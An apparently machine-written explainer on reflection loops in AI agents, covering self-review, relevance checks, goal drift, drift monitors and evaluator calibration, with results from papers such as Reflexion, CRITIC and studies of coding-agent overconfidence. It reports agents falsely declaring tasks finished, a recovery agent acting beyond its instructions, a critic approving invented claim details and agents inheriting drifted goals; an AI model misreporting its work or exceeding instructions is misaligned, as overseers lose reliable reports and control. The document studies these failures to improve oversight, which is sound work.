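# Reflection loops in AI agents: how re-checking steps during a task works, what it gains, what it costs and how it fails

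## What a reflection loop is and where the idea came from

A reflection loop is a cycle in which an AI system produces some work, judges it, and revises it if it falls short. The best-known early versions date from the spring of 2023, when people mostly used language models to answer one question at a time. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person checking each step. This makes the loop's job harder, because an early mistake can spoil the later work that builds on it rather than just a single answer.

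### The vocabulary, with an example

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as searches or code edits, and reading their results. A plain chatbot would answer from what it learned in training. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the agent's cycle in the coding agent Claude Code, where the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats. One turn of that cycle is a step. If a user asks an agent to compare the refund rules of KLM, Delta and Qantas, one step might be deciding to look up KLM's policy, searching for it and reading the page that comes back.

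A trajectory is the full sequence of steps an agent takes in one attempt at a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation, so a check that reads only the agent's own report can pass a failed task.

Models read and write text in tokens, which Addy Osmani's *Context Window* estimates at roughly three quarters of a word each. The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can look back on while it writes; Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to working memory. Anthropic's flagship models have windows of up to a million tokens, which the company puts at about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Search results and earlier replies fill the window as an agent works.

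The harness is the program around the model that runs the tools, manages the context window and controls when checks happen. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. A model may re-check its reasoning unprompted, but only the harness can guarantee that a check takes place.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) gives a formal version of the agent cycle that shows why mistakes carry over from one step to the next. At step *t*, the agent forms its memory from its previous memory, a new observation, its last round of reasoning and the feedback on its last action, then reasons and acts on that memory. An error at step 3 therefore becomes part of the input to step 4.

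Steps can go wrong in at least two ways, by straying from the user's question or by getting a fact wrong. In the airline example, suppose the assistant opens a Qantas page that mentions frequent-flyer points and spends its next step on when points expire. Everything it notes may be true, but the user didn't ask about that. A step that stays on topic can still be wrong, for example if Delta's page allows a full refund within 24 hours of booking and the assistant writes down "24 hours before departure".

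A fact-checker would pass the note about points because it is accurate, even though it doesn't serve the request. A reviewer who checked only whether each step served the request would miss the misreading in the note about Delta. An evaluator needs the user's request to catch the first error and the Delta page to catch the second.

### The loop itself

Stripped of detail, the loop looks like this:

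```
work = produce(task)
repeat at most N times:
    verdict = judge(task, work, evidence)
    if verdict is "good enough":          # decide
        return work                       # stop: approved
    work = revise(task, work, verdict)
return work                               # stop: limit reached, no approval
```

`judge` stands for the evaluator, which can be the same model that did the work (self-review), a separate model, or an ordinary program such as a test suite. The loop has two exits, and work that leaves by the bottom one has never passed a check.

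"Work" can mean a plan, one step, a batch of steps or the finished answer, so a check can happen at several points in a trajectory. The earliest is before the agent acts. A check on the assistant's plan could stop the detour into Qantas points before the assistant wastes a search on it. An engineer at Anthropic described a similar approach in an app-building harness, where the agent writing the code and the agent evaluating it first had to agree on what "done" would look like.

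A check after every step could catch the Delta misreading while the page is still the most recent item in the context window. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to state with each action how confident it was that the whole attempt would succeed. Checking only at set points, such as after each airline, is a compromise that uses less compute. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) placed checkpoints a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through coding runs.

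The last place is when the agent tries to declare the task finished. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes the `/goal` command, which has an evaluator model test the user's condition each time Claude tries to stop. The evaluator sends Claude back to work until it meets the condition or runs out of turns. A check this late can reveal that the comparison leaves out Qantas, which is hard to see from any single step. By then, though, the wrong Delta rule may have affected the assistant's recommendation.

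### Three papers from 2023

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used separate prompts to have one model write a draft, give feedback on it, and rewrite it using that feedback. The example prompts steered the model towards feedback that identified particular phrases and proposed a concrete change. Earlier drafts and comments stayed in the prompt so that the model could avoid repeating itself, and the loop ran for at most four rounds. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, they claimed an average gain of about 20 percentage points.

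The gains behind that average varied widely by task. On dialogue replies, scored by which reply judges preferred, GPT-4 went from 25.4 to 74.6. On maths problems it went from only 92.9 to 93.1, and GPT-3.5's score did not change. Madaan and colleagues attributed the small maths gains to the models rarely noticing their own errors. In 94% of the maths cases, ChatGPT responded that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, it could often fix the answer, and the gain rose above 5 points.

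*Self-Refine* worked on single outputs. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents, with each pass of the loop covering a whole attempt at a task. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the trajectory, and after a failure a third component writes a short lesson in plain language. The harness then resets the environment, and the actor starts again with the lesson in its context window, usually alongside no more than two others. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, one agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found the mug but went wrong with the lamp. In its lesson it noted which desk the lamp was on, and on the second attempt it went straight there.

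With this method the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, and Shinn and colleagues claimed 91% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. The evaluators relied on more than a model's opinion of its own work. In the best ALFWorld runs, the evaluator was a hand-written rule that was triggered when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. In the programming runs, the model wrote unit tests, small programs that try the code on known inputs, and the harness ran them.

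Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with one part removed at a time, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full method solved 68%. With tests but no written lessons, the agent still solved 60%. With lessons but no tests, it solved 52%, which was worse than GPT-4 alone, because the agent couldn't detect when its code was already right and made the code worse by continuing to edit it.

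In their question-answering runs, the evaluator gave the agent even more help by checking each answer against the dataset's answer key, which the assistant comparing airlines doesn't have. Van Duijn and colleagues list the use of such keys among the flaws that critics later found in some studies of self-reflection.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) had the model check its answers with outside tools. For factual questions, the model searched Google, criticised its answer against what it found and rewrote it, for up to three rounds. For maths, it ran its program in a code interpreter and read the result. With ChatGPT, the paper reported gains of 7.7 points in F1 (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) on three question-answering sets and 7.0 points on three maths sets.

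They also ran the loop without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, ChatGPT's first answers matched the reference answer exactly 32.7% of the time. The loop raised that to 40.3% with search, but only to 33.1% without it. On the GSM8k maths problems, ChatGPT's score rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 2.1 points with the interpreter and lost 1.8 without it. Gou and colleagues concluded that outside feedback is crucial. Their data support that strongly for facts and more weakly for maths, though later work cited in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) confirmed that models struggle to correct their reasoning unaided.

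### The loop as a product setting

Developers can now use a ready-made reflection loop instead of building their own. Confluent's *Improve Agent Output with Reflection Workflows* documents one, a preview feature of the company's data-streaming service offered only for evaluation and testing. The developer defines a drafter and a critic, each with its own prompt and, optionally, its own model and tools. The critic returns a verdict (`APPROVED` or `REQUIRED_CHANGES`), a confidence score, a list of issues and suggestions. The loop ends when the critic approves the draft or, if the developer chooses, when the confidence score reaches a threshold (0.8 by default).

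`MAX_ITERATIONS` caps the number of rounds and defaults to ten. Each round uses one model call for the draft and one for the critique, so a cap of five can mean ten calls for one input. If the loop reaches the cap before the critic approves a draft, the harness returns the last draft even though the critic has just rejected it.

In Confluent's worked example, an insurance customer reports a "broken windshield" and a pair of map coordinates. The first draft of the claim record has no repair cost, so the critic's feedback calls for one, gives a typical range of $200 to $500, and requests the size of the crack if the description includes it. The second draft puts the cost at $350, the midpoint of that range, and describes a crack about six inches long on the passenger side. The critic approves this draft with a confidence of 0.95, although the customer's report included none of these details.

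The customer didn't mention a length or a side in the report. The critic had the original report in its prompt and instructions to look for low-confidence assumptions, so it could have caught the invented detail. This is sample text from a manual, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. But it is the same kind of error as the Delta one, a detail that is on topic and well formed but unsupported. Here, the request for more detail helped produce it.

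Anthropic sells a comparable setting, described in *Define outcomes*, in which a grader scores the agent's work against a written rubric. The grader uses a separate context window so that the agent's earlier choices don't influence the grade.

### How to score an evaluator

How well a loop works depends on the quality of its verdicts, which researchers measure in several ways. The first two rows below use an example in which the airline assistant takes 100 steps and gets 20 wrong.

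| Measure | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Share of wrong steps that the evaluator passes | It passes 5 of the 20 wrong steps: 25% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of sound steps that it flags | It flags 8 of the 80 sound steps: 10% |
| AUROC | Chance that it scores a random good case above a random bad one; 0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect | Good steps score 0.9 and 0.6, bad ones 0.7 and 0.3: three of four pairs in the right order, so 0.75 |
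| Calibration | How well its stated probabilities match what happens | Of ten steps that it rates 80% likely to be right, five are: a gap of 30 points |
| Overconfidence | Average predicted success minus actual success | It predicts 73% and the truth is 35%: 38 points |

Plain accuracy can't replace the first two measures. The imaginary evaluator judges 87 of 100 steps correctly, but one that never flagged anything would judge 80 correctly. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports self-verification accuracy of 70–87%, but adds that this range hid an increasing failure to recognise correct answers that stayed in the loop.

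Misses can also do more harm than false alarms. On HumanEval, 40% of the Python solutions that failed *Reflexion*'s self-written tests were correct, but the loop still gained 11 points because only 1.4% of the solutions that passed were wrong. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of the passing solutions were wrong, and the loop did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone (77.1% against 80.1%). Shinn and colleagues explain that an agent facing a false alarm may spot the faulty test and leave its code alone, whereas a miss ends the loop with a bad answer.

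AUROC can also mislead when the cases are steps from long runs, because a predictor can score well by telling early steps from late ones, without any insight into the work. In Hathidara's ALFWorld recordings, the trained model's confidence reached an AUROC of 0.681. A predictor based only on how far along the run was and how much the model had written reached 0.787, presumably because failing runs tend to last longer. To correct for this, Hathidara compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step number.

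Conversely, an evaluator can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for picking out the bad jobs. If 35% of jobs succeed and it gives every job a 35% chance, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5. The 73% and 35% in the table are real figures from GPT-5.2-Codex reviewing the output of coding agents built on the same model across 100 software tasks. Those reviews were far too optimistic, and Kaddour and colleagues measured their AUROC at 0.58, which is barely better than guessing at ranking.

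The Brier score partly measures both properties. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *c* and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a stated probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.01 if the work succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. When the true chance of success is *p*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)². This is smallest when *c* equals *p*, so an evaluator trained on this score does best by stating the true probability.

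This matters for settings like Confluent's threshold of 0.8. Work that the critic rates at 0.8 may be right only half the time, and the loop would still accept it. Raising the threshold will help only if the critic tends to rate good work above bad work.

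## Checking whether a step still serves the task

A relevance check compares an agent's recent work with the task the user set. It is meant to catch goal drift, in which the agent gradually departs from that task through steps that each look reasonable. The airline assistant's detour into Qantas points is a small example.

### What the check takes in and returns

The most important input to the evaluator is the user's original request. The agent's latest subgoal isn't a safe substitute, because it may itself have drifted. For example, a page about expiry dates matches the search "when do Qantas points expire" even if that search doesn't help with the user's request. The evaluator should also receive the user's constraints, such as economy fares only or no bookings, any changes the user has approved since, and enough recent steps to show where the agent is heading.

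The evaluator then has to judge whether the step helps with the request directly or prepares for a step that will. If it checked only for direct help, it would flag many necessary steps. For example, closing a cookie banner has nothing to do with refunds, but the assistant may not be able to read KLM's page until it does so.

The result can be a label, a score, or just a sentence that the agent reads before it acts. For the Qantas detour, a useful result might be:

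```
verdict: off_track
reason: the request is about refunds; this step looks up when points expire
last useful step: opened the Qantas fare conditions
```

The harness can use the label to decide whether to intervene. The agent can use the reason to see what to fix and the last line to see where to return.

### Three designs

The simplest design has no separate evaluator. In ReAct, a common pattern for agents, the model writes a short thought about what to do next and then acts. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) instead instructs the model to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal". In the paper's example, a ReAct agent finds a spray bottle and writes that it needs to take it. The ReflAct agent writes that it is at cabinet 2 and has found the bottle, which brings it closer to placing the bottle on the toilet. The model then picks its action with that sentence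 in its context window, and repeats the cycle at every step.

On ALFWorld, the household game from the *Reflexion* experiments, this check raised GPT-4o's success rate from 85.1% to 93.3%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, went from 29.1% to 60.5%, but the 70B version gained only 2.3 points. On ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, GPT-4o gained 1.9 points. Kim and colleagues did not test maths or coding.

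It's hard to say how much of this comes from checking relevance, because reflection also helps the agent keep track of its surroundings. In one run, an agent holding a lettuce tried to cool it with a fridge while standing at a countertop, and nothing happened. In its next reflection, it worked out that it had to be at the fridge. The agent had remembered its goal throughout but had made a mistake about where it was. Still, the comparison with the goal seems to matter. When Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B merely state its situation or its goal before acting, it did worse than with ReAct.

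ReflAct produces no verdict for the harness to act on, so nothing stops an agent that reflects badly. In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) built a check for phone agents that does produce a verdict. They first disrupted 116 phone tasks with pop-ups, rotated screens, taps that didn't register and similar problems. When the disruption was a message notification, the average success rate of six models fell from 73% to 13%, though judging by the scores, probably only about five tasks had this disruption. Some agents dismissed an interruption correctly and then lost track of the task.

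In one recovery method, the harness prompts the agent's own model before each action with the current screenshot and the recent actions. The model checks whether the agent is stuck repeating itself, whether its last action had the intended effect, whether something such as a pop-up is blocking it, and whether the screen still belongs to the original task. The last of these is the relevance check, and its answer must be `on_track`, `off_track` or `uncertain`. After an `off_track` verdict, a recovery agent receives the original goal and the last subgoal that served it, with instructions to find the shortest way back to the right screen and then return control without trying to finish the task.

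One of the tasks was to set the screen brightness to maximum. The agent, GUI-Owl-7B, opened the quick settings panel, dismissed a message notification and ended up back on the home screen. It then declared success without touching the brightness slider. With the check switched on, the model marked the home screen as off track, and the recovery agent reopened the panel. Liu and colleagues report that it also dragged the slider to maximum. In their own showcase, therefore, the recovery agent completed the task even though its instructions ruled that out.

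The method cut GUI-Owl-7B's failures from 60 to 50 on the disrupted tasks and from 44 to 35 on the undisturbed ones. The second result suggests that the agent was straying from the task even without interruptions. But these figures combine the effects of all four judgements, and each task ran only once, so they can't show what the relevance check contributed.

Both of these designs can change course based on one judgement. *AgentTether*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), combines several signals and requires evidence before it intervenes. Its live checks run only when an agent is retrying a task it has failed. The harness compares the agent's behaviour with the original goal and with guidance produced by an analysis of the failed run. Zhao and colleagues added the live checks because agents tended to stop following guidance that they received only at the start. Across 173 retries, 99%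 complied at first, 71% had not broken any of the guidance by step 5, and the share dropped below half at step 13.

The harness looks for four things:

- The agent keeps calling the same tool with the same inputs.
- The agent's action is far in meaning from the goal. A model turns both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the harness measures how much they differ.
- The agent has not taken the corrective actions in the guidance, or attempts a destructive action that the guidance doesn't call for.
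- The agent has made a good deal of progress, or is about to submit its work, with corrective actions still undone.

A single odd step is often exploration, so the harness smooths the difference-in-meaning score over about five steps. The new average is 0.3 times the latest score plus 0.7 times the old average. Suppose the average is 0.2 and the assistant makes a strange look-up that scores 0.9. The average rises to 0.41, below the 0.55 threshold for gathering information, so the harness does nothing. A second such step raises the average to about 0.56, which crosses the threshold. Destructive actions have a threshold of 0.35, so a destructive step with the same score would trigger a closer look immediately. A separate model has to confirm high-risk cases.

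Even then, the harness intervenes only if the guidance supports the correction and enough time has passed since the last one. It usually intervenes by adding a short note to the result of the agent's latest tool call, and it stops once the agent has taken all the corrective actions. Because this check runs after the tool has finished, a warning about a deletion comes too late to prevent it.

Zhao and colleagues tested the live checks on simulated customer-service tasks that Qwen3.7-max had initially failed. On retrying 83 banking tasks, the agent passed 39 with guidance alone and 49 with guidance and live checks. The live checks helped in 13 tasks and hurt in 3. In those 13 tasks, most interventions were reminders about unfinished corrective actions. The checks made little difference on retail tasks, and on airline tasks they helped twice and hurt twice. These results support reminding an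 agent of a specific list more than measuring drift with embeddings. They come entirely from retries, which begin with a diagnosis that a first attempt wouldn't have.

### Grading retrieved documents

An agent can also drift from its task because of what it reads. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages from a document collection and adds them to the model's context window before the model answers. Irrelevant passages can make the answers worse than they would be without retrieval, according to *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026).

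*Self-RAG* (2023) trained a model to grade passages as it writes. The model first decides whether it needs to look anything up. If so, it retrieves several passages. For each one, it marks whether the passage is relevant, writes the next part of the answer, and marks whether the passage supports what it wrote. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a further mark rates how useful the whole response is. A separate critic model inserted these marks into the training texts so that the model would learn to produce them.

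Relevance and support need separate marks because a page can be relevant without supporting what the model wrote, as with the misread Delta page.

*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) moved the grading to a small separate model, which scores each passage against the question from −1 to 1. What happens next depends on two thresholds:

- If at least one passage scores above the upper threshold, the system keeps the relevant parts and discards the rest.
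- If every passage scores below the lower threshold, it throws them all out and searches the web.
- In any other case, it combines the retrieved passages with web results.

On a question set called PopQA, the thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99, so the system discarded everything only when the grader gave every passage almost the lowest possible score. The design was this cautious because results in early experiments without the middle option depended heavily on the grader's accuracy.

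*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) reports a more recent test, using a question-answering system for a scientific facility. The system scores each draft answer, giving relevance the most weight, and searches again if the score is too low or if less than half of the retrieved evidence is supported. A self-critique that takes less computation handles simple failures first. On a subset of the test questions, answers improved substantially once the score threshold reached 0.3. The developers tuned the score's weights by hand, so the 0.3 threshold is unlikely to carry over to other systems.

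These graders compare a passage with a question, which works well when the user wrote the question. But an agent writes its own searches, so if the airline assistant has drifted to searching for expiry dates, a page about expiry dates will get a high grade. A harness that grades passages for an agent should therefore give the grader the user's request as well as the search.

### Why drift is hard to catch

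Drift builds up gradually from actions that each seem plausible on their own, according to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which introduces a trained agent that detects and corrects it. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared ways of detecting drift in runs where the agent used only legitimate tools but left the user's task. They tried nine measures that assess one step at a time, each with three models, and the best combination reached an AUROC of 0.73. When a model instead scored whole trajectories on whether the agent had kept to its role, its goal and the available evidence, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99.

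The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of seeing more steps, because some of the single-step measures, such as the model's uncertainty about its next words, have little to do with the task. The whole-trajectory scores also came after the runs had finished, too late to intervene. For live use, He and colleagues have a model list the task's requirements before the agent starts. The monitor then tracks which requirements remain open and treats any work after the agent has met them all as a warning sign.

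A check against the plan can also flag sensible changes. If Delta's website is down, the assistant might look for the same rules in an archived copy. The check would flag this step even though it still serves the request. Zhao and colleagues suggest that something similar happened on their airline tasks, where legitimate exploration can resemble drift.

Researchers can run into the same problem when they measure drift. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) gave a game-playing agent an external store that held its plan. The rate at which the agent abandoned the plan was 0 with the store and 1, the maximum, without it. But in the runs without the store, the software worked out the plan in the background and never showed it to the agent, so it's not surprising that the agent didn't follow it. The result also rests on two measurable runs of one game, and no agent in the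 project completed a level.

Arjmandi's distinction between two kinds of drift is more useful. An agent can forget its goal, or it can remember the goal but lose track of what it refers to. An assistant makes the second mistake if it remembers that it is comparing airline refund rules but records KLM's rule as Delta's. If it checks only whether its work is about airline refunds, it will miss the mistake.

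### Drift inherited from another agent

If the evaluator reads the same context as the agent, whatever misled the agent may also mislead the evaluator. The best evidence comes from *Inherited Goal Drift*, a March 2026 study by Menon, Saebo and colleagues, although they tested agents that took over a task, not evaluators.

In their main simulation, an agent manages a fund with instructions to maximise profit. Over 30 steps it receives market data, news and messages from stakeholders, some of which press it to invest in environmentally friendly stocks instead. The simulation makes the two aims incompatible. Menon and colleagues measure drift at each step as

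drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) ÷ total budget

If the agent has invested its whole budget, its drift is the share in the wrong stocks. If its goal is profit, a fund with 70% in profitable stocks and 30% in environmental ones has a drift of 0.3.

In simulations run with ten random seeds, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift or none at every one of the 30 steps when working alone, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted more. The researchers then gave the newer models a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting and generally made the drift worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue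 it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini pursued low emissions as an intermediate goal for 32 steps, after which it was due to switch to profit. The newer models replaced it 10 steps after the switch, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift to zero. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. A relevance check on each purchase would have missed this, and an evaluator would have had to look at the whole portfolio to notice it.

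An evaluator that reads the agent's full transcript is in a similar position to these models. It may state the right goal and still approve work that doesn't serve it, just as some of the models named the goal and failed to act on it. This is an inference, and judging a trajectory may be easier than steering one. Still, it is a reason to give the evaluator the original request and the current state of the work, without the agent's justification for what it did.

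The effect also depends on the setting. In a second simulation, agents had to rank emergency-room patients by insurance status while under pressure to rank them by medical need. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably. The main takeover test used a single GPT-4o-mini run, so another run might have given different results.

### Hours-long builds that stayed on task

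More recent agents, working without a misleading history, look much better. In *3D GameDev Arena*, a benchmark that Bai, Jian and colleagues published in November 2026, agents built browser games from written specifications of 2,500 to 5,100 words. A typical build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the model, and about 700 to 1,100 tool calls. The harness compacted the agent's context several times during the build, which might make an agent forget its task.

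To measure goal retention, Bai and colleagues divided each run into quarters and randomly drew up to eight operations, such as file edits or commands, from each. An AI reviewer then labelled each operation as serving the goal, departing from it or unclear. Goal retention is the share of operations that served the goal, leaving out the unclear ones. Some departures broke rules about how to work, for example by starting to code when the instructions were only to plan, so they also calculated goal retention without those departures.

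| Model | Goal retention, all builds | Without broken process rules | Goal retention, largest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.1% | 99.3% | 94.5% |

The agents showed no sign of drift towards the end. On the largest tasks, Kimi K3's goal retention was lowest in the first quarter of the run, at 84.5%, then 94.0%, 98.8% and 96.2% in the next three. GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at 100% throughout, even as the share of its operations that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4%. Nearly all of the work outside the plan still served the goal, usually because the scope had changed with approval. An evaluator that compared its work with the original plan would have raised false alarms.

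The figures have some weaknesses, partly because the reviewers were language models that judged operations one at a time, which is when gradual drift is easiest to miss. The sample covered about 8% of operations, all from finished builds. The agents also had a lot of help from their harness, which gave each task to a fresh sub-agent, kept a record of progress and reviewed each completed task against the specification. That review is a kind of relevance check, so the study can't show that strong agents would stay on task without one.

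A goal retention rate of 99.7% suggests that adding a check after every step would gain little, because only about 3 steps in 1,000 depart from the goal. Suppose an evaluator catches all three but also flags 1% of the sound steps. It would raise about 13 alarms per 1,000 steps, 10 of them false, and each false alarm could push a good run off course. Early in its largest tasks, Kimi K3 had a retention rate of 84.5%. At that rate, the same evaluator would raise about 163 alarms per 1,000 steps, and only 8 would be false.

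For a strong agent with a clear written specification, relevance checks are therefore better saved for moments when drift is likely. The experiments suggest that these are a handover from another agent, an interruption and a change of goal. A check near the start on whether the agent is following its working instructions would also have caught some of Kimi K3's lapses. Weaker agents such as GUI-Owl-7B probably need checks more often.

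Relevance checks would not have fixed most of the games' faults, because the agents were nearly always working on the right game. The best model scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether its games worked as specified. Kimi K3 stayed on task almost as well as the two GPT models, yet its games had an expected win rate of 26% in blind comparisons by human players, compared with 69% for each GPT model's games.

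## Whether a model recognises its own wrong steps

Most of the faults in those games were mistakes in on-topic work, so catching them requires checking whether the work is correct. An agent that checks its own work has to notice that something is wrong before it can locate the error and fix it. To correct its misreading of Delta's rule, the airline assistant would first have to question its comparison, then trace the problem to the note about Delta and reread Delta's page.

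Models seem to be weakest at noticing their own errors, as the *Self-Refine* maths results suggested. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) cites further work in which detecting errors was the main bottleneck, and other work in which models without guidance struggled to find where their reasoning went wrong.

A review can also lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The net effect on accuracy is the share of answers the review fixes minus the share it spoils, so accuracy may change little even when the review fixes and spoils many answers.

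### When the answer key does the noticing

The best-known evidence against self-review comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They used separate prompts to have a model answer a question, review its answer and write feedback, then answer again with that feedback in its context window. They ran this for up to two rounds. The model received no outside information and had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

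The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the GSM8K maths problems and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The last column comes from a separate version in which the harness checked each answer against the answer key and ended the loop as soon as the answer was right.

| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
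|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |

GPT-4 answered a sample of 200 questions from each set, so its fall from 95.5% to 89.0% means 13 fewer correct answers. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is much larger and was measured on the full set of 1,221 questions.

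Earlier papers, including *Reflexion* in its question-answering runs, reported gains because they used an answer key to decide when to stop the loop. The loop ends as soon as the model answers correctly, so the model can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the loop continues, the model can infer that its last answer was wrong, and on a multiple-choice question it can rule that option out. The harness finds the mistakes by checking each answer against the key, so the model only has to produce a different answer.

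Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. On CommonSenseQA, they suggest, the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to reconsider makes it more likely to choose one of them. Rewording the prompt didn't solve the problem. With three different review prompts, GPT-4-Turbo scored between 88.0% and 91.0% on GSM8K after one round, against 91.5% without review.

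Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of *Self-Refine*'s writing experiments, where self-correction had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. The feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

Extra answers were more useful when no model judged them. On GSM8K, a majority vote over nine GPT-3.5 answers scored 88.2%, while a debate between three copies of the model, which also used nine answers, scored 83.0%.

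The "cannot" in the paper's title is no longer true in general. By 2024, researchers had trained a model to improve slightly on a second attempt, and by 2026 open models without such training could improve whole plans by reviewing them. The paper's explanation for the failure has held up better. Newer studies test it more directly by having a model estimate how likely its work is to succeed and comparing that estimate with the actual result.

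### What coding agents predicted

Kaddour and colleagues ran such a test in February 2026 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and separate agents built on the same model as each attempt then estimated its chance of success.

One version of the estimating agent saw the task and the existing code before the work began. A second saw the run so far, during the work. A third saw the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) afterwards. A fourth also saw the patch, but was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate. All four could read the code but not run the tests.

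| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

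Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. A harness that accepted work based on these estimates would let through most of the failures.

All three models were slightly worse at ranking their attempts after seeing the patch than before starting work. This is odd because the later estimate draws on more information. The differences are small, and the study can't establish any one of them. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Gemini solved only 22 tasks, which leaves few successes to rank. The pattern is still suggestive because it appeared in all three models.

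Kaddour and colleagues think that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. One task was to add a new dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent put the chance of success at 45%, because the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying software, would be hard to know. The reviewer saw a tidy patch whose logic seemed sound and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

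#### Doubt during the run

Confidence fell over the course of 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, below the true rate of 27%.

The models' growing doubt gave the harness little basis for stopping failing runs early or calling for help, because average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within 5 points throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in successful runs, by 46 points against 38 in failed runs. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the second and third.

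Claude's estimates at the halfway point were on average only 10 points too high, much closer to the truth than its estimates before or after the work. This average is misleading, because Claude had become more pessimistic about everything and its estimates separated successes from failures barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52).

#### Asking for bugs

Instructing the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three, sometimes because they found a real fault. In a task for the library catalogue OpenLibrary, the patch added one line so that searches would return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer judged this reasonable and put the chance of success at 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further and found that a later function would drop the identifier from the results. It put the chance at 25%, and the patch did fail.

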